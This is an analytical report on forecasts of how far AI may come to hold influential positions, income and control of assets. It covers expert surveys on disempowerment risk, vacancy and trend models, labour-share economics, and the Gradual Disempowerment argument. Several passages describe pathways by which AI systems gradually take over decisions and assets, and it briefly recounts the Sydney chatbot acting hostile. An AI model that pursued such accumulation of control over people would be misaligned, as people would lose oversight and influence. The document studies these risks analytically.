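Researchers have surveyed far more people about the danger that humanity loses power altogether. In 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers and asked some of them how likely future AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The 1,321 researchers who answered gave a median of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The mean is much higher because some researchers gave very high probabilities.

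The answer also depends on who responds. Before a public event at Harvard University, the organizers asked the audience almost the same question, and the mean answer was 50.5 percent. People who attend a talk about AI risk are probably more worried than most AI researchers, and the audience answered more than two years later, after AI had improved a lot.

*Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) reports that between 37.8 and 51.4 percent of the researchers in the AI Impacts survey gave at least a 10 percent chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) cites the survey's mean estimate of 14.4 percent for extinction within 100 years, and warns that people use "doom" to mean extinction, permanent disempowerment or any existential catastrophe. The difference matters for a count of positions, because disempowered people might still hold every title, while extinction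 would leave nobody in office.

The survey asked only about permanent and severe disempowerment, so these probabilities do not measure the share of influential positions that AI will hold. Suppose one researcher sees a 5 percent chance that AI takes every influential position and a 95 percent chance that it takes none. Another is certain that AI will hold 40 percent of them and that people will be able to take them back. The first would answer 5 percent and the second would answer zero, even though the average share they expect AI to hold is 5 percent for the first and 40 percent for the second.

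Surveys of concern are even further from estimating AI's share of influential positions. In the survey for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts each chose the three types of AI risk, out of 24, that worried them most for 2025 to 2030. Power centralization came second, chosen by 23.5 percent, just behind weapons and cyberattacks at 26.8 percent. If everyone had chosen at random, about 12.5 percent would have chosen each risk. The experts are clearly worried about power, but this doesn't show how large a change they expect, since someone can be very worried about even a small change, or calm about a large one.

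Brandt and Segal report that 75 percent of respondents to the Council on Foreign Relations survey discussed earlier expected nonstate actors to gain leverage over the state by 2035. This forecast is about organizations, not AI in leading positions.

### Administrative disempowerment

The Forecasting Research Institute has also looked for near-term events that would help forecasters predict the distant future. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters between 2022 and 2023. They asked each person how likely AI was to cause human extinction (defined as a world population below 5,000) by 2100, and which earlier events would change that estimate. They then turned the answers into 75 forecasting questions.

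Eight superforecasters estimated how likely each event was and how much it would change their minds. The researchers used these answers to calculate each question's value of information, which is high only if the event is reasonably likely and would change the forecasters' minds substantially.

How useful an event is to watch depends on both its probability and how much it would change a forecast. Suppose a forecaster puts the risk of extinction at 1 percent. She thinks a certain event has a 10 percent chance of happening, and she would raise her estimate to 4 percent if it did and lower it to about 0.67 percent if it didn't. On average, learning whether it happened would move her estimate by 0.6 percentage points (0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 0.33). Another event might raise her estimate to 50 percent, but if it has only a 1-in-1,000 chance of happening, the average change is about 0.1 points, so the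 first event is more useful to watch.

One of the most informative questions was about "administrative disempowerment", which would occur if AI systems in any country did at least one of the following by 2030:

- Froze assets affecting at least 1 percent of the population, or worth at least 0.5 percent of GDP, for more than a year.
- Prevented at least 5 percent of voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election.
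- Restricted the movement of more than 3 percent of residents for three months or longer.
- Limited internet access for more than 10 percent of the population for three months or longer.
- Legally restricted access to certain housing or jobs for more than 5 percent of citizens for a year or longer.

This question scored 3.55 percent on a scale where 100 percent is the most anyone could learn about extinction from a question. Only a question about AI causing large-scale deaths scored higher, at 6.34 percent. The best of ten popular questions from forecasting websites scored 0.28 percent.

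This indicator measures harm to the public, so it could move in the opposite direction from AI's share of positions. A badly designed fraud detection system might freeze the bank accounts of 1 percent of a country's people for over a year while AI held no influential position. AI could also effectively hold half of the world's cabinet posts without freezing anyone's assets or stopping anyone from voting. The score of 3.55 percent measures how much eight people thought they would learn about extinction, not the probability of such harm.

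### Extending a trend

Without direct forecasts, a researcher could try to project AI's share from data, most simply by extending a trend. For example, Anthropic's index of the work that Claude leads rose from under 1 percent in February 2026 to 26 percent in August.

The forecast depends on the type of curve used. A straight line from 1 to 26 percent would reach 51 percent in February 2027. If the share instead multiplied by 26 again, it would reach 676 percent, which is impossible. Forecasters often avoid this problem with a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that rises slowly at first, speeds up and then levels off near a maximum.

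On a logistic curve with a maximum of 100 percent, the odds grow by the same factor in every period. The odds are AI's share divided by everyone else's share. The calculation has four steps:

1. In February the odds were 0.01/0.99, or about 0.0101.
2. In August they were 0.26/0.74, or about 0.351, which is roughly 35 times as high.
3. Another six months at the same rate would raise them to about 12.2.
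4. Odds of 12.2 correspond to a share of 12.2/13.2, or about 92 percent.

This projection is fragile because it uses only two measurements, and many curves pass through any two points. The February figure was "under 1 percent", and if it was really 0.5 percent, the projection rises to 96 percent. The curve's maximum matters far more. If people at Anthropic will always lead 60 percent of the work, perhaps because they want to choose the projects themselves, the maximum is 40 percent. A logistic curve with that maximum also passes through 1 and 26 percent, but reaches only about 40 percent in February 2027.

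Even if Anthropic's index reached 92 percent, AI's share of world leadership would not necessarily rise with it, because the index measures tasks rather than positions. An engineer can give Claude a task and take it back the same day, but a government may have to change the law before it can appoint an AI to office.

Extending a trend in the odds also fails if AI holds none of the 1,000 positions on a list, because its odds are then zero and multiplying them by 35 still gives zero. A forecaster would have to assume some small starting share, and the predicted date of an AI majority would depend heavily on that assumption. Extending a trend could become useful once researchers have measured the share of positions itself for several years.

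### Waiting for vacancies

The other approach starts from how positions change hands. An organization usually has to wait for a vacancy before it can appoint an AI, unless it dismisses someone early. If AI gets a fraction *f* of new appointments and people stay in a position for *T* years on average, AI's share after *t* years is:

share = *f* × (1 − e^(−*t*/*T*))

Here e is a mathematical constant, about 2.718. The term e^(−*t*/*T*) is the fraction of positions that have not changed hands since the start. The rest have had at least one new appointment, and AI holds a fraction *f* of them.

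Suppose AI gets half of all new appointments and average tenure is seven years. After five years, 49 percent of positions still have their original holders and 51 percent have changed hands. AI holds half of that 51 percent, or just over 25 percent of the total. With the same tenure, other assumptions give these shares:

| AI's share of new appointments | After 5 years | After 10 years | After 20 years |
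|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.1% | 7.6% | 9.4% |
| 50% | 25.5% | 38.0% | 47.1% |
| 100% | 51.0% | 76.0% | 94.3% |

Even if AI filled every vacancy from today on, people would still hold nearly half of the world's most influential positions in five years. Organizations in 2026 appoint AI to almost none of these positions, and AI's share of appointments would more likely rise gradually. If that share rose steadily from zero to 50 percent over the five years, AI would end up with about 14 percent of the positions, compared with 25 percent if it received half of all appointments from the start.

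Other changes to the assumptions would make AI's share grow faster. If average tenure were three years, as it might be for posts that change with every government, and AI received half of new appointments, it would hold 41 percent of positions after five years. The formula also assumes that AI office-holders leave as often as people do, but AIs don't retire or die. If they never left, their share would be 30 percent after five years and 76 percent after 20.

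New companies could break the limit, because they don't have to wait for anyone to leave. Suppose that over five years, 150 new companies, all run by AI, displace 150 of the 500 largest companies, none of which ever had to choose an AI over a human. If AI also gets 25.5 percent of the top jobs at the 350 remaining companies, it runs about 239 of the 500, or 48 percent.

How likely AI is to hold a large share of the world's most influential positions depends on how fast large companies fail. The venture capitalist Vinod Khosla told Fortune (2025) that he expects companies in the Fortune 500, a list of the largest American companies by revenue, to disappear faster in the 2030s than before. He makes money by investing in the start-ups that would replace them, so he has a reason to expect this. Even if he is right, people might run the new companies. The argument also doesn't extend to governments,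 because a start-up can't drive a finance ministry or a central bank out of business.

The formula also works only for formal holding. If a minister starts approving an AI's proposals without reading them, the AI effectively holds the position while the minister stays in office. If many officials did this in the same year, AI's effective share could rise as fast as the Anthropic index while its formal share stayed near zero. A forecaster who applies the formula to both kinds of holding could badly underestimate how quickly AI might take over decisions.

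### Few forecasters, vague questions and no feedback

Eighteen people are too few for a reliable forecast, especially as nobody selected them to be representative. Their forecast may also have been out of date. In about December 2024, Metaculus still showed a 6.9 percent chance that a large company would openly have an AI chief executive before January 2025. Perhaps some forecasters thought that a case like NetDragon's Tang Yu counted. More likely, they predicted when the question opened in March 2024 and never updated.

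Having more forecasters helps, but their forecast can still be wrong. Metaculus also covers "weakly general" AI, a single system that can pass a fixed set of tests. In December 2024, the median forecast in Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) was October 2026, with 1,581 forecasters. By 2026, about 1,700 people had taken part and the median was 20 months later, in June 2028, even though AI had improved rapidly in the meantime.

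Many forecasts about power are also hard to check. To find out whether a $100 billion company could fire all its staff with very little effect, someone would have to fire them or estimate what would happen. Ren and Khoja's 2028 forecast relies on what an owner says, which may be unreliable. An owner might exaggerate the AI's role for publicity, as some companies with "AI chief executives" seem to have done, or hide it from regulators.

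People who write forecasting questions often choose something easier to check than whether AI holds influential positions. Manifold's *Will major institutions call human labor "uncompetitive" vs AI in some domain* stood at 73 percent for the end of 2040, with about four traders. Anyone can check what institutions have published, but institutions might call human labor uncompetitive in translation while people still run every government.

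Predictions without a clear test are even less useful. In a Pew Research Center collection of expert views, the author Richard Watson wrote that 2035 was a bit early for people to become more deeply dependent on machine intelligence, and that 2045 was more likely. He may be right, but people in 2045 could disagree about whether this had happened, even given the same evidence.

Long-range forecasters also get no feedback in time to improve their forecasts. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel how long a software task AI would be able to complete 80 percent of the time by the end of the year. The median expert predicted tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. On May 8, before the survey closed, METR reported 3.1 hours for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. The experts could see within weeks that progress was probably faster than they had thought. Someone who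 predicts that a trillion-dollar company will have an AI chief executive in 2065 may not live to see how accurate the prediction was.

Ren and Khoja's list includes predictions that people can check soon. They gave a 90 percent chance that AI would complete software tasks of at least eight hours about half the time by the end of March 2027, and METR's central estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 had already passed that level in early 2026. This is good evidence that they understand how fast AI is improving, but much weaker evidence that they can predict whether boards and owners will put AI in charge, which depends on trust, law and self-interest as well as ability. Their 2028 forecast will be a better test of that.

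Forecasters could create more such tests with McCaslin and colleagues' method. Their questions for 2030 were on average nine times as informative about extinction as popular questions from forecasting websites, although this result comes from only eight people, who made some of their judgments very quickly. A similar study of influential positions could ask experts which events by 2030 would most change their forecast of AI's share in 2050. Such events might include a large listed company letting an AI approve acquisitions without a human signature, or a government dismissing a minister for overruling its AI system.

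## Human and AI shares of income and wealth

Economists have forecast AI's effects on income and wealth in much more detail than anyone has forecast whether AIs will become chief executives or ministers. The economic forecasts are relevant to who will hold power because money brings influence, but they predict several different things.

The *labour share* is the fraction of national income paid for human work, mostly as wages and salaries. The *capital share* is the rest, which goes to the owners of machines, buildings, software and other assets. The *control share* is the fraction of assets that AI systems decide how to use, whoever owns them. It can be high or low whatever the labour and capital shares are.

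### When the shares part

Suppose AI does all the work in a country and people own all the capital. Nobody earns a wage, so the labour share is zero. But all the profits go to people, so the human share of income is still 100 percent. Other arrangements give other combinations:

| Who works, owns and decides | Labour share | Human income share | AI control share |
|---|---|---|---|
| People do the work, and own and manage the assets | 60% | 100% | 0% |
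| AI does the work, but people own and manage the assets | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| AI does the work and manages the assets, but people own them | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| AI does the work and manages the assets, and companies without human owners hold 30% of them | 0% | 70% | 100% |

People lose income to AI itself only in the last case, which would require companies without members, like the one Bayern described. In the third case, people receive all the income, but AI decides how to use every asset. Whether the owners could still overrule the AI depends on law and politics.

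The labour share is also a poor measure of who holds the top jobs. Suppose an economy with an income of $30 trillion pays its 10,000 top executives $5 million each, or $50 billion in total. That is less than 0.2 percent of income, so the labour share would hardly change if AI took all 10,000 jobs. AI could also halve the labour share by taking over most office and factory work while all of those executives kept their jobs.

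### How automation changes the labour share

Economists often study automation with task-based models, which treat the economy as a list of tasks, such as reviewing a contract. People or machines perform each task, depending on which is cheaper. The labour share is the fraction of spending that goes to the tasks people perform.

Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, use a model of this kind for the United States. The Anthropic Institute, which is part of Anthropic, published the paper in September 2026. In simplified notation, their approximation for the proportional change in the labour share is:

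change ≈ −(1 − *n*)*A* + (1 − *σ*)*Aa* − (1 − *σ*)(*K*/*L*)*r*

The letters have these meanings, with values from the middle one of the paper's three scenarios for 2030:

- *A* is the fraction of human work, measured by the wages paid for it, that AI takes over completely (0.09).
- *n* is the number of new human tasks that appear for each task AI takes over (0.25).
- *a* is the cost saving on a task that AI performs (0.45 on a logarithmic scale, or about 36 percent).
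- *σ* measures how easily buyers can replace one task with another (0.5, which means not very easily).
- *K*/*L* is the capital share divided by the labour share at the start (0.4/0.6).
- *r* is the increase in the cost of renting capital (0.045, or about 4.5 percent).

The calculation has four steps:

1. AI takes over 9 percent of human work. The wages for that work now go to the owners of the AI, which by itself would reduce the labour share by 9 percent of its value.
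2. One new human task appears for every four that AI takes over, so the loss shrinks to 6.75 percent.
3. AI's tasks become cheaper, but the economy still needs the human tasks that go with them. People's tasks therefore make up more of total spending, which adds back about 2 percent.
4. Higher demand for computers and other capital makes capital more expensive. More spending goes to its owners, which takes away another 1.5 percent.

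Together these changes reduce the labour share from 60 percent of income to 56.4 percent. The full model, which also includes unemployment and wages that adjust slowly, gives 56.1 percent.

AI can lower the labour share of income even when it saves companies little money. If a company replaces a clerk who earns $50,000 with software that costs $49,000, it saves only $1,000, but workers lose $50,000 in income. Economists call this "so-so" automation, and widespread use of it could lower the labour share a lot without making the country much richer.

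Wages can be higher with AI even if the labour share is lower. In the middle scenario, the average wage in 2030 is 2.1 percent higher than it would be without AI, because total output is 8.3 percent higher. The result depends heavily on how easily the economy can add capital. When Korinek and colleagues made capital much harder to add, the average wage was 1.6 percent lower than without AI. With unlimited capital at an unchanged cost, it was 5.6 percent higher. The labour share barely differed between these two cases, at 55 and 57 percent.

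### Could the labour share fall to zero?

In *We Won't Be Missed* (2025), the economist Pascual Restrepo argues that human workers' share of income could fall toward zero, and that the economy would keep growing without human work. He assumes that AI can do all economically valuable work given enough computing power, and that computing power keeps expanding.

Restrepo distinguishes bottleneck work, which the economy needs more and more of to keep growing, from supplementary work, which it can grow without. Producing energy might be a bottleneck, and performing in a theatre might be supplementary. The number of people is limited, so growth would eventually stall if a bottleneck depended on them. AI therefore ends up doing all the bottleneck work, though people may keep some of the supplementary work.

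From then on, a worker earns what it would cost to have a computer do her job. An employer won't pay more than that, and competition between employers keeps her from earning less. Her wage can remain steady while her share of the economy shrinks.

Suppose replacing all human workers would take 100 units of computing power, and each unit earns $50,000 a year. If the economy uses 100 units of computing power, human workers earn half of all income. If it uses 900 units, they earn 10 percent, and with 9,900 they earn 1 percent. A worker whose job takes one unit to replace earns $50,000 in each case. But if better software let a hundredth of a unit do her job, her wage would drop to $500.

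The argument is convincing if its assumptions hold, because a fixed amount of human work has to become a small part of an economy that grows without limit. But it gives no date for this, so the labour share could be far from zero for decades even if Restrepo is right.

Work that only people can supply would change Restrepo's conclusion. Some customers want a human priest, nurse or athlete and would refuse a machine that did the job equally well. The size of the effect depends on whether spending on such work keeps up with income. Suppose a country earns $100 billion and spends $20 billion on work that has to be human. If income and this spending both grow tenfold, people still earn at least 20 percent of income. If income grows tenfold but the spending only doubles, the spending falls to 4 percent of income, and Restrepo's conclusion is nearly right.

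Laws can also reserve work for humans. Delaware requires corporate directors to be human, so companies incorporated there would have to pay some people even if AI could run every board. But a director who signs whatever an AI proposes earns the same fee as one who makes the decisions, so such laws could support the labour share without preserving much human influence.

The other assumptions can also fail. Shortages of energy, land or chips could stop computing power from growing. AI might also never manage some bottleneck task, and the people who could do it would become more valuable as everything else got cheaper. This happens in the most extreme scenario of the model that Korinek and colleagues use, where AI takes over much of the office work but none of the physical work, and wages outside office occupations end up 34 percent higher than without AI.

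### What experts expect by 2050

The largest collection of forecasts on these questions comes from Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. Between October 2025 and February 2026 they surveyed five groups about the American economy:

- 69 economists
- 27 people who work at AI companies
- 25 researchers and other professionals who work on AI policy
- 38 superforecasters
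- 401 members of the general public

The paper mostly groups people from AI companies and AI policy together as AI experts. Respondents spent an average of eight hours on the survey, so they probably thought about their answers more than people do in an ordinary survey. But only about 3 percent of the experts the researchers contacted completed it. Only two of the economists came from the group the researchers had chosen for being well known, which included Nobel laureates.

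Each respondent estimated the likelihood of three scenarios for AI's abilities at the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant that can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person a day. In the moderate scenario, it can do almost all programming jobs that take a person five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere people can.

In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks. It finishes years of research in months or days, and robots can help in any home or factory. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a summary of the paper, adds that AI could run businesses as well as a competent chief executive. All three scenarios describe what AI can do as cheaply and reliably as people, without specifying how much anyone uses it.

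On average, economists gave the slow-progress scenario a 38.6 percent chance, the moderate one 47.4 percent and the rapid one 14 percent. Superforecasters were a little more skeptical, giving slow progress 45 percent and rapid progress 12.6 percent. The public gave rapid progress 18.1 percent.

Respondents then forecast economic outcomes, both overall and assuming each scenario came true. These are the median forecasts for 2050:

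| United States | Latest figure | Economists, overall | Economists, if progress is rapid | AI experts, if progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour share of income | 55.5% (2025) | 50% | 45% | 40% |
| Adults who work or are looking for work | 62.6% (2025) | 58.3% | 55% | 54% |
| Wealth held by the richest 10% of households | 71.2% (2023) | 75% | 80% | 80% |

Even with rapid progress, the median economist expects people to earn 45 percent of national income through work 20 years after AI becomes able to run a company competently, far above Restrepo's figure of zero. More than half of adults would still be working or looking for work, although Karger and colleagues estimate that AI would shrink the workforce by about 10 million people.

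Economists expected such moderate effects partly because electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to raise productivity, and because power plants and data centers take years to build. These are good reasons to expect a delay, but 2050 leaves a lot of time for adoption. The survey also displayed historical data prominently, which the researchers acknowledge may have kept the forecasts too close to the past.

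Economists were also very uncertain about the rapid scenario. Their combined forecasts gave a roughly one in seven chance that fewer than 45 percent of adults would be in the workforce in 2050.

The groups disagree about which work may remain human. If AI progress is rapid, economists expect care and service jobs to grow from 46 percent of the workforce to 57 percent by 2050. AI experts expect 50 percent, and the public expects a decline to 42 percent. If the economists are right, these jobs could considerably slow the fall in the labour share.

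The part of the survey most relevant to influential positions ranked 43 groups of occupations by expected job growth from 2025 to 2030. Respondents generally expected the number of jobs for "chief executives, senior officials and legislators" to grow. But each person ranked only ten groups, and this group includes the heads of many small organizations. The ranking also concerns only the number of jobs, so a chief executive would count even if AI made all her decisions.

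Household incomes could rise even if labour's share of income falls. The median economist expected a typical household to earn about $93,000 in 2050, after adjusting for inflation, compared with $81,000 in 2023. If AI progress was rapid, the forecast was $100,000, even though economists also expected the richest 10 percent to own a larger share of wealth.

### Disagreement about AI or about economics

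Forecasters could disagree about the economy in 2050 because they expect different AI, or because they expect the same AI to have different effects. Tom Cunningham argued in 2025 that the main disagreement was about AI itself, but Karger and colleagues tested this and concluded that it was about AI's effects.

Three hypothetical economists illustrate the difference between disagreeing about how likely rapid AI progress is and disagreeing about its effects. Maria gives rapid progress a 10 percent chance. She expects 55 percent of adults to be in the workforce if it happens and 59 percent if it doesn't, so her overall forecast is 58.6 percent. Tom expects the same effects but gives rapid progress a 30 percent chance, so his forecast is 57.8 percent. Lena agrees with Maria about the 10 percent chance but expects much larger effects, with 45 percent of adults in the workforce after rapid progress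 and 55 percent otherwise, so her forecast is 54 percent.

Maria disagrees strongly with Tom about AI and agrees with Lena, yet her forecast is less than a point from Tom's and 4.6 points from Lena's. The real economists' forecasts also differed mostly for reasons other than their views about AI.

Karger and colleagues split the variance of economists' forecasts, a measure of how widely they spread, by source. For the size of the workforce in 2030, disagreement about effects within a scenario accounted for 11.6 percent of the variance, and disagreement about which scenario would happen accounted for 0.2 percent. For 2050, the figures were 39.7 and 0.2 percent. Nearly all the rest came from each economist's own uncertainty.

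The finding is weaker for 2050 than it appears from these numbers. The scenarios describe AI only in 2030, so two economists who both assume rapid progress until then may still expect very different AI in 2050. The calculation would count that difference as a disagreement about economics. People may also have imagined different AI in the "rapid" scenario, since it combined software and robots. The researchers think this had little effect because most written explanations assumed similar AI. They did not publish the same breakdown for the labour share.

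The result is more convincing for 2030, and another survey supports it. In February 2026, members of the Forecasting Research Institute's regular panel gave rapid progress a higher probability than the people in this study did, but their economic forecasts were about the same.

Better forecasts of AI's abilities would settle only a small part of the disagreement about jobs and income, and the same could be true of influential positions. Two people might agree that AI in 2030 will be as good as a competent chief executive and still disagree about how many boards will put it in charge.

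### The Anthropic Institute's three scenarios

The scenarios from Korinek and colleagues end in 2030 and vary both AI's abilities and how much people use it. In the modest scenario AI is a fairly ordinary technology, in the substantial one it matters more than the internet did, and in the extreme one it performs almost half of today's office and professional work. The last three columns compare each scenario with an economy without AI:

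| Scenario for 2030 | Work done with AI | Labour share | Total output | Total wages | Income from capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | 4% | 59.4% | +1.6% | +0.6% | +3.1% |
| Substantial | 12% | 56.1% | +8.3% | +1.4% | +18.9% |
| Extreme | 30% | 45.2% | +32.4% | +0.5% | +81.4% |

In the extreme scenario, workers as a group earn almost exactly what they would have earned without AI, so nearly all of the additional income goes to the owners of capital. If these owners are people, the human share of income is still 100 percent. But unemployment among office and professional workers reaches 17.9 percent, and those who lose their jobs and own no capital don't benefit from the additional income.

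Anthropic has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells the kind of AI that the scenarios describe. The authors used Claude as a research and writing assistant, and their estimate of how much work AI affects today relies partly on data about Claude's use. They write that the views are their own and not necessarily Anthropic's. The paper shows what would have to happen for the labour share to fall to 45 percent within four years, but it gives no probabilities and so doesn't predict that this will happen.

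In the extreme scenario, the labour share falls by 15 percentage points, from 60 to 45 percent. Economists who assumed rapid AI progress expected it to fall by only about 3.5 points by 2030, from 55.5 to 52 percent. (The starting figures differ because the studies measure the labour share differently.) The fall is larger in the extreme scenario even though its AI is in some ways weaker. It leaves out advances in robotics, whereas the rapid scenario in the other study includes robots that can work in any factory. Most of the gap must therefore come from assumptions about how fast companies adopt AI and whether it replaces workers or helps them.

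Ordinary Americans' expectations are closer to the substantial scenario. Korinek and colleagues surveyed 10,980 adults in August 2026 and ran their answers through the model, which gave a median labour share of 57.2 percent in 2030. Of the respondents, 19 percent said AI could already run a small online business without employees, and 52 percent thought it would be able to by 2030. Many people thus expect AI to be capable of at least small-scale management without expecting most human work to disappear.

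The model can't show whether AI will manage larger companies, because it puts managers in the same group as salespeople and office clerks and gives all of them the same wage. Its results would be the same whether AI replaced every manager and no clerks or replaced an equal amount of clerical work instead.

### When AI-controlled assets grow faster

AI could also gain a larger control share without taking anyone's job, if the assets it controls grow faster than the rest. For example, its share would rise if AI systems controlled 1 percent of all assets and those assets grew by 12 percent a year while the other 99 percent grew by 8 percent.

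At the start, the other assets are 99 times as large as the AI-controlled ones. The ratio of AI-controlled assets to the rest grows by a factor of 1.12/1.08, or about 1.037, every year. To reach half of all assets, AI needs this ratio to grow 99-fold, which takes about 126 years. A higher growth rate or a larger starting share shortens the time:

| AI's starting share | Growth of AI-controlled assets | Growth of other assets | Years until AI controls half |
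|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 12% | 8% | 126 |
| 10% | 12% | 8% | 60 |
| 1% | 30% | 8% | 25 |
| 10% | 30% | 8% | 12 |

The example's most important assumption is that humans never withdraw the assets. If the owners withdrew and spent about 3.6 percent of the AI-controlled assets at the end of each year, growth of 12 percent would shrink to 8 percent and AI's share would stay at 1 percent. With growth of 30 percent, they would have to withdraw about 17 percent a year to keep the share at that level. Taxes, fines and theft would have the same effect as withdrawals.

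AI-controlled assets could grow faster than people's even if AI were no better at investing. Suppose all assets earn 12 percent a year. People spend an amount equal to 4 percent of their assets on housing, food and retirement, and reinvest the rest, so their assets grow by 8 percent. An AI system has no such expenses, so if its owners let it reinvest everything, the assets it controls would grow by 12 percent.

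The example also assumes that growth rates never change, which becomes absurd over long periods. After 126 years, total assets would have grown more than 30,000-fold. The 25-year example avoids this problem but needs growth of 30 percent a year. In the extreme scenario from Korinek and colleagues, capital earns an average of only 8.3 percent after depreciation. An AI with a small fund might do much better by finding opportunities that others have missed, but it would probably run out of them long before it controlled half of all assets.

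Owners could also hand over more assets, which would matter more than a difference in returns. If AI starts with control of 1 percent of assets, and people transfer 5 percent of what they still control to it each year, AI would control more than half within 14 years even if all assets grew at the same rate. If AI earned higher returns, more owners would want to transfer assets. A forecaster would therefore learn more from how much people transfer to AI each year than from how well AI invests it.

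## The argument that human influence will shrink

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that enough choices to rely on AI, each sensible on its own, could permanently end humanity's influence over the economy, culture and the state, even if no AI seizes power or wants it. For example, a company may let AI choose its suppliers because AI gets better prices. A ministry may let it draft regulations because it works faster, and a lonely person may prefer AI's company to other people's.

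The argument starts from two things that keep governments and companies serving people's interests. One is deliberate action, such as voting, striking, boycotting companies and choosing what to buy. The other is that governments and companies depend on people. A government that let its workers starve would soon lose its tax revenue and its army, so it has a reason to feed them even if nobody protests. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence may protect people more than votes do, and that it is easy to overlook because no society has ever been without it.

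In simplified form, the argument has six steps:

1. AI becomes a better or cheaper substitute for people in nearly every role, including leadership.
2. Organizations that keep people in those roles lose out to competitors that don't.
3. Institutions serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers.
4. Once institutions stop needing people, they drift away from what people want.
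5. Losses of influence in the economy, culture and the state make one another worse.
6. People can reverse the result only with great difficulty, or not at all.

AI could effectively hold a large share of influential positions even if only part of this argument is true. It would be enough for AI to become better than humans at leading and for organizations that keep human leaders to lose out to competitors. If a forecaster gives each of the six steps an 80 percent chance, assuming the earlier steps hold, she should give a 64 percent chance to AI replacing human leaders under competitive pressure (0.8²), but only a 26 percent chance to permanent human disempowerment (0.8⁶).

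### The economy, culture and the state

Consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of US GDP, and the share of income paid to workers has stayed near 60 percent for over a century. People earn wages and spend them, so companies make what people want. If AI did the work, most people would have less to spend, and companies would have less reason to make things for them. AI systems would also make more of the decisions about investments, suppliers and hiring.

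Kulveit and colleagues expect several pressures to push companies in this direction. A human expert needs years of training, while a company can copy an AI for the price of the computing power. Employers must pay minimum wages and social security contributions for a clerk but not for software. People may also stop learning skills they expect AI to take over. If medical students avoid radiology because they think AI will soon read every X-ray, hospitals will run short of radiologists and have to buy the AI sooner.

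In the cultural version of the argument, ideas, customs and art compete to spread. Until now they have needed people to spread them, which has limited how much harm they could do. A cult that kills all its members, for example, can't spread any further. If AI systems could create ideas and pass them on to one another, an idea could keep spreading however much it harmed people.

Kulveit and colleagues give a small early example of a pattern surviving in AI systems without anyone planning it. In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes behaved like an emotional and hostile character called Sydney. Users posted the conversations and newspapers wrote about them, so Sydney ended up in the text that companies use to train new models. A few lines of instructions can now make other companies' models behave like Sydney. However, people did most of the spreading, because they found Sydney fascinating.

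The state depends on people to pay taxes, serve as soldiers and police, and apply the law. Soldiers can refuse a leader's orders, which AI systems loyal to that leader would not do. Officials use judgment when they apply a rule, and citizens can usually read the rule themselves. If AI systems wrote and interpreted the laws, the laws might become so complex that citizens needed another AI to understand them. Governments would have strong reasons to hand this work to AI, since it works around the clock, takes no bribes and builds no power base of its own, and rival states would be adopting it too.

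### Relative and absolute disempowerment

People could lose influence and still live well. Kulveit and colleagues call it relative disempowerment when people keep or increase their wealth but control a shrinking part of the economy, culture and government. In absolute disempowerment, they can no longer reliably meet their basic needs or protect their basic freedoms.

Suppose people control an entire economy and earn $100 billion. Decades later they earn $200 billion, but the economy has grown to $2 trillion and AI systems direct the rest toward projects of their own. People are twice as rich but control 10 percent of the economy instead of all of it, so their disempowerment is relative. It becomes absolute if AI's demand for land and energy makes food, housing and heating ten times as expensive, because people's doubled income then buys a fifth as much of these as before.

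Kulveit and colleagues compare relative disempowerment in culture to the situation of many Indigenous peoples in North America. Artists from these peoples have better tools and a larger audience than ever, but their cultures have little influence on the countries where they live. In politics, elections could continue and public services could improve while AI systems determined the content of laws and how officials carried them out.

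Relative disempowerment would be hard to notice, because the usual signs of trouble, such as poverty and unrest, might be absent. It would also be enough to give AI a large share of influential positions. People would probably resist absolute disempowerment much more strongly, but by then they might have little power left to resist it.

### Will AI replace leaders too?

Most automation so far has replaced people in narrow tasks and left the decisions to other people. *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) describes how AI could take over junior work in a large office-based company and eventually make the decisions too. Its example is an AI system in 2030 that works 20 percent faster and 10 percent better than any junior employee and costs $10,000 a year, at least 80 percent less than a person.

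Drago and Laine describe a process they call pyramid replacement, in which a company replaces its staff with AI from the bottom up. The company first hires fewer beginners, which avoids the bad publicity of firing anyone. As AI improves, it stops hiring juniors altogether, and a recession then gives it a reason to lay off the ones it still has. It replaces middle managers next, leaving only the top executives, who remain partly because they decide whom to replace. Finally, the board concludes that AI would run the company better than the executives do.

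Drago and Laine consider the last stage the most speculative. They think long-term planning, taste and local knowledge might keep human chief executives ahead for years. They also list regulation, unions and skeptical investors among the things that could slow every stage.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best-known case for slow change in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish what AI can do from how fast organizations change to use it. For example, the gains from electricity came slowly because factory owners had to redesign their buildings and the work. Organizations are especially careful where mistakes are dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect more and more human work to consist of controlling AI, which would leave people in charge even if AI did most other work.

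Slow adoption delays the first two steps of the argument but doesn't refute them, because factories did switch to electricity in the end. The delay still matters a great deal for forecasts about a specific date. The prediction that people will move into controlling AI is a more serious challenge, since it denies that AI will replace people in leadership. That prediction holds only if human control improves results or the law requires it. Drago and Laine expect that keeping people in the loop will eventually make the work slower and worse.

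### What comparative advantage guarantees

Economists' standard reply to the claim that AI will leave people with nothing to do is that people will still have a comparative advantage in something. Even if AI is better at everything, both sides gain if people specialize in the work where AI's lead is smallest.

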